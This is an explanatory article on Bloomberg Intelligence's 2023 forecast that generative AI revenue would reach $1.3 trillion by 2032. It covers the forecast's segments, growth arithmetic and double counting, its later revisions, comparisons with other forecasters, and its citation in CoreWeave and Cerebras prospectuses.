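# Bloomberg Intelligence's 2023 Forecast of a $1.3 Trillion Generative AI Market by 2032

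## What did Bloomberg Intelligence forecast, and what does the number count?

On 1 June 2023 Bloomberg Intelligence (BI), the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, forecast that yearly revenue from generative AI would grow from $40 billion in 2022 to about $1.3 trillion in 2032. Generative AI systems produce text, images, code, sound or video on request. BI counted sales of hardware, rented computing, software and services, along with advertising that AI helps to make or place, so the forecast covers much more than chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. BI raised the 2032 figure to $1.8 trillion in 2025 and to $2.3 trillion in 2026, according to Structured Retail Products' *Generative AI market could reach US$2.3 trillion by 2032*.

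Bloomberg Intelligence (BI) writes for investors. In its 2024 slide presentation *Generative AI*, BI reported having more than 475 professionals in 12 offices and covering more than 2,000 companies, and it offered its research as help with investment decisions. BI adds in a disclaimer that the research is not investment advice or sufficient grounds for an investment, and that its employees may hold the securities they analyze. BI is separate from the Bloomberg News newsroom, which covered the forecast the day it came out. Investors mostly want to know whose sales will grow and by how much, which probably explains why BI described the technology's future in terms of total sales.

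Mandeep Singh, a senior technology analyst at BI, led the report. He said the world was "poised to see an explosion of growth in the generative AI sector". ChatGPT was then six months old, and investors were already enthusiastic about AI. Bloomberg News reported that the chipmaker Nvidia had briefly reached a valuation of $1 trillion that week, after its shares rose 28% in little more than a week. But shares in the software firm C3.ai fell as much as 24% on the day BI released the report, because the company's sales outlook had disappointed investors.

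The headline growth rate was 42% a year. This is a compound annual growth rate, the constant yearly rate that would take revenue from $40 billion to $1.3 trillion in ten years. The end figure is 32.5 times the starting figure, and the tenth root of 32.5 is about 1.416, which means growth of just under 42% a year. At that rate, revenue doubles roughly every two years.

A rate of this kind is calculated from only the two endpoints, so it doesn't show revenue for any particular year in between. If revenue grew at a steady 42% a year, it would still be only about $645 billion in 2030, and more than half of the ten-year increase would come in 2031 and 2032.

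### What goes into the $1.3 trillion

BI bases its categories on the distinction between two kinds of computing work, training and inference. Training is building a model by adjusting it on large amounts of data, and inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary*, which the AI chipmaker wrote for prospective shareholders, splits AI into the same two stages. It explains that inference can grow so large because demand depends on how many people use a model, how often they use it, and how much computing each use takes. A developer pays for training before it has anything to sell, and for inference once customers start using the model.

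News accounts of the forecast give two figures for training in 2032. Bloomberg News put the infrastructure needed to train models at $247 billion, while Voicebot's *Generative AI Revenue Will Reach $1.3T in 2032* gives $473 billion. Both are right, because the larger figure includes the smaller one. *Generative AI to Become Trillion Pound Market by 2032*, by Graham Turner, a journalist at the Scottish technology site Digit, gives a more detailed breakdown in pounds. It lists the $247 billion as £197 billion of "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing that customers rent from a cloud company. It also lists £105 billion for AI servers ($134 billion in the Bloomberg News account) and £73 billion for AI storage. Storage comes to about $92 billion at the exchange rate implied by the infrastructure figures, so the three items total $473 billion.

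Voicebot also gives $280 billion for software and $380 billion for services. Together with training infrastructure, that makes $1,133 billion and leaves roughly $167 billion of the total unaccounted for. The missing segment appears to be inference devices, a category that Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT to Fuel $1.3 Trillion AI Market by 2032, BI Report Says* (2023) mentions without a figure. Turner's list supports this reading because it has two further hardware items, computer vision products and "conversational AI devices", which convert to about $61 billion and $108 billion and together match the gap, allowing for rounding. A March 2024 version of the forecast, quoted in The Magazine Manager's *Trillion Dollar Tech*, also supports it. In that version, BI expected $640 billion from hardware as a whole and $470 billion from training, a difference of $170 billion.

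| Segment | Revenue in 2032 | Share of total | Main items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training infrastructure | $473 billion | 36% | Rented infrastructure, $247 billion; AI servers, $134 billion; storage, about $92 billion |
| Inference devices (the apparent remainder) | about $167 billion | 13% | Conversational devices, about $108 billion; computer vision products, about $61 billion |
| Software | $280 billion | 22% | Specialized assistants, about $89 billion; coding assistants; infrastructure software |
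| Services | about $380 billion | 29% | Probably AI-assisted advertising, $192 billion; other services |

Bloomberg News reported that AI-assisted digital ads would bring in $192 billion a year by 2032, making them the second-largest single line after rented infrastructure, but Voicebot's breakdown has no segment for them. They can't be an addition to the four segments, because the total would then be nearly $1.5 trillion. They also don't fit within the $280 billion for software, because assistants account for about $89 billion of that, and adding the ads would leave nothing for the coding assistants and infrastructure software that BI also counted. That leaves services, and both Bloomberg News and Bloomberg Law refer to "advertising and other services".

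The labels leave some doubt about what the $380 billion covers, however. In the March 2024 wording that The Magazine Manager quotes, BI named services, ads and gaming as separate segments. Most likely, the $380 billion is a catch-all that some summaries shortened to "services", and it includes advertising, probably gaming, and the consulting and support work that the word normally suggests. If so, roughly half of "services" is advertising, and consulting and support make up at most the other half.

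There is a gap on the inference side too. When someone puts a question to a chatbot, the model usually runs in a data center and not on the person's own device. None of the reported 2032 lines clearly covers that computing. Turner describes the rented infrastructure as serving to train large language models (the text-producing models behind chatbots), and the remaining hardware lines are for devices and products. The cost of running models in data centers may sit inside the rented infrastructure all the same, or reach the total only through the price of the software that depends on it. BI's later research does give the work a heading: CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI computing, cites BI figures in which "AI inference/fine-tuning" stands next to training infrastructure. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a narrower job.)

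### The predicted shift away from training

The revenue mix in 2022 was very different from the one in the table. According to Voicebot, 85% of generative AI revenue that year came from computing infrastructure for training, 10% from inference, and 5% from software, web and professional services. On a total of $40 billion, that is about $34 billion, $4 billion and $2 billion, so very little of the money came from people paying to use a model.

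BI expected training infrastructure to grow to about 14 times its 2022 level, while its share of revenue fell from 85% to 36%. Software and services together would grow about 330-fold, from about $2 billion to $660 billion, though this comparison is rough because the 2022 categories may not match those for 2032 exactly. Just over half of the revenue added over the decade would therefore come from products that barely had a market when BI made the forecast. The $2 billion starting point is at least plausible. A week later, S&P Global Market Intelligence's *Generative AI Software Market Forecast to Expand Near 10 Times by 2028* (2023) counted only the revenue of 263 software companies and arrived at $3.7 billion for 2023, rising to $36 billion by 2028.

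The reasoning behind the shift is that developers must spend heavily to train a capable model before they have a product. Voicebot describes the high training costs of 2022 as typical of a market still in its research and development phase. Once the models exist, software companies can build them into their existing products, businesses can commission their own versions, and each new user adds to the demand for inference. Turner gives the same order, with training infrastructure in the near term and then a gradual move to inference devices, digital ads, specialized software and services. BI also saw room for fast growth in education and the life sciences, given early uses of ChatGPT, though both were starting from a small base.

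Investors can fund training for some years, and in 2023 they largely did. But every later step in the forecast, including the $280 billion software market, depends on paying customers.

BI named four likely winners: Amazon's cloud division, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Nvidia. The choice follows from the forecast's segments. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft all rent out computing, the largest item in the forecast, and BI expected businesses to move more of their work onto such clouds. Alphabet also sells advertising, Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Nvidia sells chips for AI servers. All four were already among the largest companies on the stock market, which suited BI's readers, who could buy their shares but not OpenAI's.

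### Revenue, and what it leaves out

The $1.3 trillion is the revenue Bloomberg Intelligence forecast that sellers would take in during 2032 alone, not over the whole decade. It doesn't subtract their costs, so companies could have high revenue and still lose money.

The forecast includes some money that would have been spent anyway. BI noted, in Voicebot's summary, that generative AI would displace existing spending in areas such as advertising and education, although much of the growth would be new. For example, if a shoe company moves $1 million of its budget from ordinary online ads to ads that an AI system writes and places, generative AI revenue rises by $1 million while the advertising industry's total revenue stays the same.

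BI also expressed the forecast as a share of a larger total, but accounts of it differ. Voicebot reports that generative AI would rise from under 1% of IT spending to 12% by 2032. Turner gives 10% and describes a base wider than IT, made up of hardware, software, services, advertising and gaming. The 12% is probably the better figure, since Bloomberg Media's *The Business Guide to AI* (2024) repeats it, though as a share of "total tech spending". Turner's description of the base is still more useful, because the $1.3 trillion includes $192 billion of ads and so makes little sense as a share of IT budgets alone. The base in 2032 would be nearly $11 trillion if $1.3 trillion is 12% of it, or $13 trillion if the share is 10%.

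BI's number is easy to confuse with an estimate that appeared two weeks later from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey. McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add between $2.6 trillion and $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. This measures something different from BI's forecast, though it is two or three times as large. McKinsey looked at 63 ways organizations might use the technology and estimated what each would be worth to them. *Generative A.I. could add $4.4 trillion to the global economy* (Gordon and Murray, 2023) reports that three quarters of the value came from customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. McKinsey thought AI could replace 20% to 45% of what companies were spending on software engineering.

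If a bank pays $2 million a year for a coding assistant and saves $5 million in programmers' time, BI's method counts the $2 million the seller receives, while an estimate like McKinsey's starts from the $5 million saved. Either number can be large while the other is small. For example, a very useful tool that competition has made nearly free would add a lot to McKinsey's total and almost nothing to BI's.

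GDP counts only the value that each business adds to the inputs it buys, which avoids counting a server once when the manufacturer sells it and again in the rent a cloud company charges for it. BI's total could include that kind of double counting because it has separate lines for AI servers and rented infrastructure. Readers therefore can't treat the $1.3 trillion as an addition to GDP or compare it directly with the size of a national economy.

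## How was the figure reached, and how sound are its assumptions?

BI built the forecast on data from IDC (International Data Corporation), a research firm that tracks sales of computers, software and technology services. Wells Fargo Advisors, a US brokerage, charted the figures in 2023 and described them as BI's forecasts "using IDC data". Bloomberg Law credited both BI and IDC in the chart it published on 1 June. Neither account describes the calculation, but BI gave a separate 2032 figure for each segment, so its analysts probably projected the segments separately and added them up.

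Bloomberg Intelligence (BI) hasn't published most of what an outsider would need to check the forecast, including how many people or businesses it expected to adopt generative AI, what it expected them to pay, and how far off the total might be. In its 2024 slides, the one on market size and the one on segment shares both cite BI as the only source. In the slides' disclaimer, BI states that it believes its information is reliable but doesn't guarantee its accuracy, which is routine in investment research.

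A software market of $280 billion could mean 500 million users paying $560 a year each, or 2 billion users paying $140. BI hasn't published which of these it had in mind, so readers can't check its assumption against subscriber counts and price lists each year. Robeco's *Artificial ingredients* (2023), published the week the forecast was released, compared such claims to the word "organic" on food packaging and advised readers to check the ingredients. BI has published the components of its forecast, but not how it measured them.

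BI's forecast was also much higher than that of IDC, its data supplier. In October 2023 IDC (2023) forecast that businesses would spend almost $16 billion on generative AI that year and $143 billion in 2027. WN Hub's *Analysts* reports a BI figure of $67 billion for 2023, about four times IDC's, even though IDC counted hardware and services as well as software. Some of the gap arises because IDC left end devices, network services and existing software with added AI features for later forecasts. But BI attributed 85% of 2022 revenue to training infrastructure, so devices and extra software features can't explain most of a $50 billion difference. The main reason is probably that BI counted the computing that AI developers and cloud companies bought for themselves and IDC mostly didn't.

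### The growth path

At a steady 41.6% a year, revenue would rise from $40 billion in 2022 to about $57 billion in 2023, $80 billion in 2024, $114 billion in 2025 and $161 billion in 2026. BI expected faster growth at first, with revenue rising by two thirds to $67 billion in 2023. Growth of 39% a year would then be enough to reach $1.3 trillion by 2032. By March 2024 BI put revenue for 2024 at nearly $128 billion, according to Statista's *Generative artificial intelligence (AI) revenue worldwide from 2020 with forecast until 2032* (2024). That is 60% more than steady growth would produce, and revenue would then need to grow by only about 34% a year over the remaining eight years. Revenue can therefore exceed the steady-growth figures and still fall short of what BI expected.

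Even 34% annual growth is a lot to sustain for eight years. IDC's October release implies that total worldwide IT spending was growing by a little under 6% a year.

Compounding also magnifies small errors in the growth rate. If annual growth were 5 percentage points lower, revenue in 2032 would be about $905 billion; if it were 5 points higher, revenue would be about $1.83 trillion. BI's later totals of $1.8 trillion and $2.3 trillion correspond to annual growth of 46% and 50% from the same $40 billion. An error range that included both later estimates would have had to extend at least $1 trillion above the original $1.3 trillion forecast.

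The $40 billion was itself an estimate. US accounting rules don't require companies to report AI as a separate segment, and Dubach (2026), in *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, found usable AI figures in the regulatory filings of only four out of 68 vendors. BI must have had to judge how much of a chipmaker's or cloud company's 2022 sales to attribute to generative AI. Its figure for 2020 also changed, from $14 billion in the June 2023 forecast, as reported by Wells Fargo, to $11 billion in the March 2024 version on Statista.

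Other firms also had trouble estimating the market's size. Between October and December 2023, IDC raised its estimate for 2023 from almost $16 billion to more than $19.4 billion. If the market was really $20 billion at the start of BI's forecast, growth of 41.6% a year would bring it to only $650 billion in 2032, and reaching $1.3 trillion would take growth of 52% a year.

### Counting the same dollar more than once

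Bloomberg Intelligence's total adds together the sales of companies that buy from each other. Suppose a designer pays $100 for a year's subscription to an image-editing app. The app company spends $60 of that on access to an AI lab's model. The lab spends $40 of the $60 on computing rented from a cloud company, which spends $25 of the $40 on servers. Together, the four sellers record $225 in revenue from the designer's $100.

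Counting only what each seller keeps, as in GDP, removes the repetition. The app company keeps $40, the lab $20, the cloud company $15 and the server maker $25 (leaving aside its own suppliers), which adds up to $100 again.

Adding up revenue across the layers of the AI industry can count the same money more than once. The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* cites an estimate from the research group Exponential View that when a customer pays the coding tool Cursor $100, about $60 goes on to the AI labs OpenAI or Anthropic, and about $30 of that goes to a cloud company. Adding the three amounts gives about $190, although the customer spent only $100. To avoid this double counting, Exponential View modeled the finances of the main labs and cloud businesses. Its founder, Azeem Azhar, explains in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that the big cloud companies don't report their AI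 business consistently, so his group has to estimate the payments between layers.

The overlap can be very large in hardware. Dubach put the annualized AI sales of four equipment makers, including Dell and Supermicro, at roughly $77 billion in 2026. Subtracting the chips inside the equipment, which Nvidia and other chipmakers had already recorded as sales, left about $11 billion.

The amount of double counting in the $1.3 trillion depends on who BI expected the buyers to be. If AI developers and cloud companies buy all of the forecast's $473 billion of training infrastructure and recover the cost through other products in the total, that $473 billion is counted twice, and the forecast without it is only about $830 billion. If banks, hospitals and governments rent much of that computing to train models for their own use, the overlap is smaller, because they are the final customers. In either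 case, some overlap between servers and rented computing is hard to avoid unless BI counted only the servers that cloud companies didn't buy. BI may have made such an adjustment, but the published figures don't show one.

Timing makes it harder to subtract the double counting. Cloud companies buy servers before they earn any rent from them, so during a building boom hardware sales can exceed everything that customers pay. In the first quarter of 2026, according to DeLong's *Exponential View Has an Informed View of the Money Flows*, customers paid about $30 billion for generative AI while Nvidia took in $81.6 billion for chips. Most of the chip money can't be a second count of customer payments, because cloud companies are spending it in the hope of later sales. A total like BI's can therefore grow for years on construction alone. If the question is whether people want the product, this is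 a more serious weakness than the double counting.

Adding up sellers' revenue is still a reasonable method for Bloomberg Intelligence's readers, since Nvidia's shareholders benefit from a chip sale no matter who ultimately pays for it. The separate segments also let an investor compare a server maker with a software company, even if their sum overstates what customers spend.

### Revenue that would have existed anyway

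The public accounts don't show how much of the $1.3 trillion Bloomberg Intelligence expected to come from sales displaced from existing products. This uncertainty is greatest in advertising, which was already a huge industry before ChatGPT and where almost anything can be called "AI-assisted".

The ad-buying company GroupM used an especially broad definition. In 2022 it classed more than $370 billion of advertising, roughly 45% of the world total, as AI-enabled, according to Mediaweek's *GroupM report explores growth of AI and the future of advertising* (2022). It predicted that this amount would reach $1.3 trillion in 2032, which matches BI's total for all of generative AI only by coincidence. By 2024 GroupM considered 69.5% of ad revenue AI-enabled. The label covers ads whose delivery or performance AI helps to optimize, for example through recommendation algorithms (Axios, 2024), so an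 advertiser's spending can become AI-enabled without increasing.

BI's $192 billion for AI-assisted ads is far more modest. Still, PwC put internet advertising at $755.6 billion in 2025, so relabeling about a quarter of existing online ads as AI-assisted would reach BI's figure without any growth. PwC also expects AI to make ads better targeted and therefore more expensive. That would be new revenue for ad sellers, though some might come out of television or print budgets.

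Software forecasts have a similar problem. The research firm Omdia expected generative AI applications to bring in $6.2 billion in 2023 and $58.5 billion in 2028, according to AI Summit London's *A New Partnership for 2026* (2025). But it raised its forecast for the whole AI software market by only $3 billion for 2023 and $13 billion for 2027. The growth rate in its generative AI forecast implies about $37 billion of sales in 2027, so Omdia had apparently already expected customers to spend around two thirds of that money on some kind of AI software.

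### How other forecasters' numbers compare

| Forecaster | What it counted | Starting figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BI, 2023 | Hardware, rented computing, software, services and ads | $67 billion in 2023 | About $323 billion in 2028, at steady growth from 2022 |
| 451 Research, 2023 | Packaged software built around generative AI | $3.7 billion in 2023 | $36 billion in 2028 |
| 451 Research, 2024 | The same | $5.1 billion in 2023 | About $52 billion in 2028 |
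| Omdia | Applications | $6.2 billion in 2023 | $58.5 billion in 2028 |
| IDC, December 2023 | Businesses' spending on software, infrastructure and services | $19.4 billion in 2023 | $151.1 billion in 2027 |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Business software and consumer platforms | $45 billion in 2024 | $1.1 trillion in 2028 |

BI's estimate for 2023 was 18 times the first one from 451 Research, the group behind S&P Global Market Intelligence's software forecast. Nearly all of that gap comes from how the two define the market. Johnston (2024) explains that 451 Research counts a company only if it sells a packaged software product with generative AI at its core, which excludes chips, servers and rented computing. If software and services kept their 5% share of BI's total from 2022, they came to about $3.4 billion in 2023. BI and 451 Research therefore seem to have agreed fairly closely on how little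 customers were paying for generative AI software that year.

The forecasts agreed less about the future. To reach BI's $280 billion of software revenue in 2032, the market in 451 Research's first forecast would have had to grow 67% a year after 2028, faster than the 58% a year projected until then. Johnston's 2024 update raised the forecast, partly because large established companies had released paid products late in 2023. The market would need to grow 52% a year from the update's 2028 figure of about $52 billion to reach BI's figure, or 48% a year from Omdia's. BI's software category is probably somewhat broader than either firm's, which would make its figure easier to reach. BI's forecast had looked aggressive beside 451 Research's first one, but within a year it was roughly a continuation of the updated one, provided that growth barely slowed after 2028.

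Definitions can change the result just as much within a single firm. IDC expected generative AI platforms and applications to earn $55.7 billion in 2027, well under half of its total when infrastructure and services are included. For AI as a whole, Dubach compares published estimates for 2025 that range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion and argues that none of them is wrong. The lowest, from the investment firm Menlo Ventures, covers what US businesses knowingly spent on generative AI. The highest, from the research firm Gartner, includes the full price of any product sold with an AI feature, so a $1,200 phone with an AI camera filter adds $1,200. By Gartner's definition, the AI market had already passed BI's 2032 figure in 2025. Dubach reconciles the estimates step by step using rough deductions, and concedes that they fit together partly by coincidence.

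BI and Morgan Stanley disagree mostly about how fast the market will grow. Morgan Stanley's *GenAI Revenue Could Surpass $1 Trillion by 2028* (2025) treats chips and other hardware as costs, not revenue. In 2024 those costs came to $213 billion, against $45 billion of revenue, so a total that included hardware, as BI's does, would have been several times larger. Even without hardware, Morgan Stanley expected revenue of $1.1 trillion in 2028, more than three times what BI's forecast implies for that year at a steady growth rate.

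Some of this comes from Morgan Stanley's broad definition of consumer platforms, a $680 billion category that includes online shopping, search and self-driving vehicles. But even the $400 billion it expected from business software is more than BI's forecast implies for the entire market in 2028, assuming steady growth. Morgan Stanley's analysts started from the wages of workers whose tasks AI could affect, which can produce very large numbers because wages are so much larger than software budgets. They also had almost two more years of evidence than BI did.

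### BI's earlier forecast for the metaverse

In 2021, BI made a similar forecast for the metaverse, a loose term for shared 3D virtual worlds, estimating that the market could reach $800 billion by 2024. NAB Amplify pointed out that BI reached this figure by counting a lot of existing technology as part of the metaverse, which put the market at $478 billion in 2020.

Mandeep Singh, who went on to lead the generative AI forecast, took a narrower view in a later report. He suggested that the metaverse could reach $140 billion by 2025, with sales growing 72% a year, as NAB Amplify reported. In 2023 BI forecast $615 billion by 2030, according to ChannelX.

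The outcome was far smaller by at least one estimate. S&P Global's *Metaverse revenue forecast through 2028* (2024) put worldwide revenue at $17.5 billion in 2023 and forecast only $54.5 billion by 2028. That isn't a fair test of the $800 billion figure, because S&P Global clearly wasn't counting the same things. The $140 billion figure is harder to defend. Revenue would have had to grow eightfold in two years to reach it from S&P Global's 2023 figure, and differences in definition would have to account for a very large gap for the forecast to be right.

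The metaverse forecast is also an imperfect comparison because about 60% of its $800 billion market already existed at the start, whereas the $40 billion of generative AI revenue in 2022 was only 3% of the 2032 total. BI could reach most of its first metaverse figure by defining the market broadly, but almost all of the revenue in its generative AI forecast had to come from growth or from sales that AI took over.

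## How has the forecast been revised, and who has relied on it?

Bloomberg Intelligence (BI) kept its 2032 total at about $1.3 trillion when it updated the forecast in March 2024. It then raised the total by $500 billion in 2025 and again by $500 billion in 2026. Over the same years, a brokerage, two companies selling shares to the public and many technology writers cited versions of the forecast.

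| Version | Revenue in 2032 | Share of technology spending | Training, and its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | $1.3 trillion | 12% (10% in some accounts) | $473 billion (36%) |
| March 2024 | Just over $1.3 trillion | – | $470 billion (36%) |
| 2025 | $1.8 trillion | – | – |
| 2026 | $2.3 trillion | 22% | $658 billion (29%) |

### A new path in 2024, and a turn toward inference in 2025

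The March 2024 version mostly changed the figures for years before 2032. BI trimmed its figure for 2020 and put 2024 at nearly $128 billion, according to Statista. If BI's first estimate of $67 billion for 2023 still stood, revenue would have had to grow 91% in one year.

BI also raised its software forecast. By March 2024 it expected generative AI to add $318 billion of software revenue, growing 71% a year from 2022, according to The Magazine Manager. TechNode Global had earlier reported a forecast of $280 billion. The $318 billion forecast and 71% growth rate imply that software brought in only about $1.5 billion in 2022.

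BI now forecast that the whole market would grow roughly 43% a year, up from 42%. At 43%, $40 billion would become $1.43 trillion in ten years, more than the original $1.3 trillion. Either BI had slightly raised its 2032 total, or it had lowered its 2022 figure to around $36 billion, which would fit with its cut to the 2020 figure.

BI changed its view more substantially in early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had said it built a competitive model for a fraction of what some leading US rivals spent, and people in the US industry began to question their own heavy investment. DeepSeek and OpenAI were also releasing reasoning models, which use more computing time on each answer. PYMNTS's *AI Investments Expected to Shift to Inference While Growing Faster Than Forecast* cites a Bloomberg News report of 17 March that BI expected companies such as Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to invest in AI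 faster than it had previously forecast. BI expected much of the money to go to inference, and The Edge Singapore quotes BI's Mandeep Singh as writing that growth in capital spending on training "could be much slower than our prior expectations".

BI expected training to take more than 40% of the largest technology companies' AI budgets in 2025 but only 14% in 2032, when inference would take nearly half. The National CIO Review's *Tech Giants to Increase AI Spend to $500B by 2032* puts those budgets at $371 billion in 2025 and just over $500 billion in 2032. On these numbers, yearly spending on training would fall from about $150 billion to about $70 billion.

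These figures are the budgets of a few very large buyers, whereas BI's market forecast adds up what sellers receive from all buyers, so the two can't be compared directly. Still, the March report probably helps explain why BI raised its market total to $1.8 trillion that year. BI argued that reasoning models would give companies new ways to make money from software, and would move some costs from development to the period after a model's release, when customers are paying to use it.

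### Why the total reached $2.3 trillion

BI gave similar reasons for the 2026 increase. Structured Retail Products lists wider use of AI agents for coding and customer service, higher token consumption, growing demand for inference, and rising infrastructure investment. Tokens are the fragments of text in which AI companies measure and bill for use. An agent usually consumes far more of them than a chatbot answering a single question, because it works through a task in many steps.

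The new numbers fit those reasons. Training accounts for $185 billion of the $1 trillion that BI added to its forecast between 2023 and 2026. The rest of the forecast, taken together, roughly doubled from about $830 billion to $1.64 trillion.

Most of the increase also seems to come from AI taking a larger share of technology budgets, with little change in total spending. At the 12% share that Voicebot reported, the original forecast implied total technology spending of about $10.8 trillion in 2032. The 2026 version implies about $10.5 trillion. Implied spending on technology other than generative AI falls from about $9.5 trillion to $8.2 trillion. Because BI rounded the shares, the true drop could be anywhere from $0.7 trillion to $2.1 trillion.

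BI may now expect AI products to replace more existing products, or it may now classify as generative AI some products it used to count as ordinary technology. BI's stated reasons, heavier use and more investment, favor the first explanation, but the published totals would look the same either way.

The comparison also depends on the two percentages having the same base. Turner's account and OODA Loop's *Microsoft and OpenAI Adapt for $1.3 Trillion Market by 2032* both give the original share as 10%. If that is right and the base is the same, BI has since cut its estimate of technology spending by a fifth. BI more likely narrowed its definition, because Turner's base included advertising and gaming, while the 2026 base covers hardware, software and services.

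Oxford Economics expects AI to reach a similar share of spending to the one BI forecasts, but later. Oxford Economics' *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026) forecasts that AI will approach 23% of businesses' technology spending in 2035, as AI spending grows from $340 billion in 2025 to around $3 trillion. Growth at a constant annual rate would give about $1.6 trillion in 2032, roughly two thirds of BI's total, though Oxford Economics covers only businesses.

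Gartner counts AI spending much more broadly than BI does, and its total for 2026 alone, which CIO Dive reports as $2.59 trillion, already exceeds BI's new figure for 2032. Very little of that total is business spending on generative AI itself. Gartner expects businesses to more than double their spending on models and agents in 2026, an increase of only $6 billion.

### BI's figures in share offerings

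Two AI computing companies used BI's research to describe their markets to investors. CoreWeave, which went public in March 2025, relied on BI in its *Prospectus* to estimate its addressable market, the total sales it says it could compete for. That market was projected to grow 38% a year, from about $79 billion in 2023 to $399 billion in 2028. The 2028 figure consists of $330 billion for training infrastructure, $49 billion for inference and $20 billion for monitoring AI workloads.

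CoreWeave described all of this as business it could support. But the training category includes revenue that developers of large language models earn from licensing them. CoreWeave rents computers to such developers, so it could receive only the part of that revenue that they spend on computing. If the category also includes that rent, it includes the same money twice.

CoreWeave's starting figure of $79 billion for 2023 is also odd, because it is supposed to cover only part of the generative AI market but exceeds the $67 billion that BI first gave for the whole.

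One explanation is that BI restated its 2023 estimate. It made the first estimate in June of that year and could have raised it once it had full-year results. Forecasters often revise past figures. For example, Gartner's latest growth rate of 47% implies that AI spending in 2025 was about $1.76 trillion, well above the $1.478 trillion in Dubach's comparison.

The other explanation is a wider scope. CoreWeave's list includes networking, workload monitoring and "cloud workloads", categories that news accounts of the 2023 forecast didn't mention. Cloud workloads could include a lot of computing unrelated to generative AI.

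The March 2024 version suggests that restatement accounts for at least some of the gap. Growth of 38% would have taken CoreWeave's market to about $109 billion in 2024. That fits within the $128 billion BI was then forecasting for all of generative AI that year, but exceeds the $80 billion implied by steady growth in the original forecast. The scope may also have changed, since fitting within the larger total doesn't rule out new items.

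Cerebras, which makes chips for fast inference, used a different part of BI's research in its own 2026 share offering. It added training infrastructure to the portion of the inference market it could sell to, for a total market of $251 billion in 2025, growing 28% a year to $672 billion in 2029.

The growth rate Cerebras cites is lower than CoreWeave's, but the amounts are much higher. At a steady 38% a year, the market CoreWeave cites would have been about $151 billion in 2025, $100 billion less than Cerebras's figure for that year. The original forecast implied only about $114 billion in 2025 for the whole market, including software and advertising. BI had evidently raised its near-term numbers a great deal, unless the definitions changed by more than the two prospectuses suggest.

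Both companies also emphasized the part of the market that suited their business. Training infrastructure makes up 83% of CoreWeave's 2028 figure, while Cerebras pointed out that BI expected inference to grow more than twice as fast as training infrastructure. Some of the difference reflects BI's change of view, since CoreWeave's prospectus came out only ten days after news of BI's more cautious outlook for training and kept the $399 billion figure from an earlier filing. That figure wasn't necessarily out of date, because the new outlook concerned the budgets of the biggest technology companies, not the whole market.

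Both companies quoted larger figures from IDC before citing BI's. IDC's figures were for AI's cumulative effect on the world economy by 2030, which CoreWeave gave as $20 trillion and Cerebras as $22.3 trillion.

In its 2026 filing, SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, put its AI opportunity at $26.5 trillion, or 93% of its total addressable market, according to Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). That is more than 11 times BI's highest forecast for 2032.

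### How advisers and writers used the forecast

Wells Fargo Advisors presented the 2023 forecast to clients under the heading "Large addressable market" and said the growth should support demand for chips, software, networking and memory. Wells Fargo measured growth from 2020 instead of 2022, which produced a rate of about 45% a year. It also discussed the risks at length, including the high cost of developing models, inaccurate answers and trade tension between the United States and China.

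Roundhill Investments used figures other than BI's to promote its fund of generative AI shares, which trades under the symbol CHAT. In its list of three reasons to consider the fund, Roundhill put the market for generative AI business software at about $121 billion, less than a tenth of BI's original total. The list also included a figure of $7 trillion for economic growth by 2032.

FAUN.dev's online course *The Trillion-Dollar AI Market* misquotes the forecast, giving the 2032 market size as $130 billion instead of $1.3 trillion, next to the correct growth rate of 42%. Those two figures are inconsistent, because growing from $40 billion to $130 billion in ten years takes only about 12.5% a year.

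The original $1.3 trillion total was still in use in 2026, when the software vendor VoxBooster called it the most-cited long-range estimate, although BI had already raised it at least once. Statista may have helped keep the number in circulation by supplying the March 2024 chart with ready-made references in several citation styles. Students and scholars can use these to cite the forecast without opening BI's report.

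Writers repeated the forecast more often than they openly criticized it. In *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside*, Jander discussed the $399 billion estimate under the heading "Big TAM, Many Risks", where TAM stands for total addressable market. Jander didn't dispute the estimate but noted alongside it that CoreWeave got 77% of its 2024 revenue from two customers. Losing either one would hurt shareholders even if the worldwide market were that large.

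The consulting firm Bain estimates that the AI market has to reach $6 trillion to justify the industry's capital spending, according to Business Standard's *Bain* (2026). Bain says much of that value must come from new innovation, not from making employees more productive. BI's $2.3 trillion forecast is less than 40% of the $6 trillion. The two firms may define the market differently, but the gap suggests that even a market as large as the one BI forecasts could be too small to pay for what companies are building.

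### Whether the forecast moved any money

None of these documents shows that anyone invested because of BI's forecast. OODA Loop comes closest to suggesting it, with a headline about Microsoft and OpenAI adapting "for" a $1.3 trillion market, but the article only describes the companies' restructuring as coinciding with BI's projections.

CoreWeave's case suggests that the forecast had little influence on the largest decisions. By the end of 2024, before going public, the company had raised $12.9 billion in debt commitments. It also had $15.1 billion of signed business still to deliver, most of it under contracts that oblige customers to pay whether or not they use the computing. A lender deciding whether CoreWeave could repay a loan would learn far more from those contracts than from an estimate of the world market in 2028. CoreWeave's later share offering, which included BI's figure in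 its prospectus, raised $1.5 billion. Jander had earlier cited a Bloomberg report that it might raise roughly $4 billion.

Companies also had alternatives to BI's forecast. Roundhill found other figures, SpaceX made its own estimate, and CoreWeave and Cerebras could both have quoted IDC's figures, which run into the trillions of dollars. A company that has already decided to sell shares will look for a market estimate to put in its prospectus, so finding an estimate there is weak evidence that it influenced the decision to sell.

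There is better evidence that investment influenced the forecast than that the forecast influenced investment, because expanding investment in infrastructure was one of BI's reasons for raising the forecast in 2026. In principle, each could increase the other if a company quoted the forecast, raised money and bought servers, and those sales then raised the next forecast. But even if CoreWeave had spent the whole $1.5 billion on servers, that would be about 0.6% of the $251 billion market that Cerebras reported for 2025. The forecast may also have had a weaker effect spread over many people, such as any Wells Fargo clients who read about a "large addressable market" and bought a technology fund, but a prospectus would not show this.

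## Have spending and revenue kept pace with the forecast?

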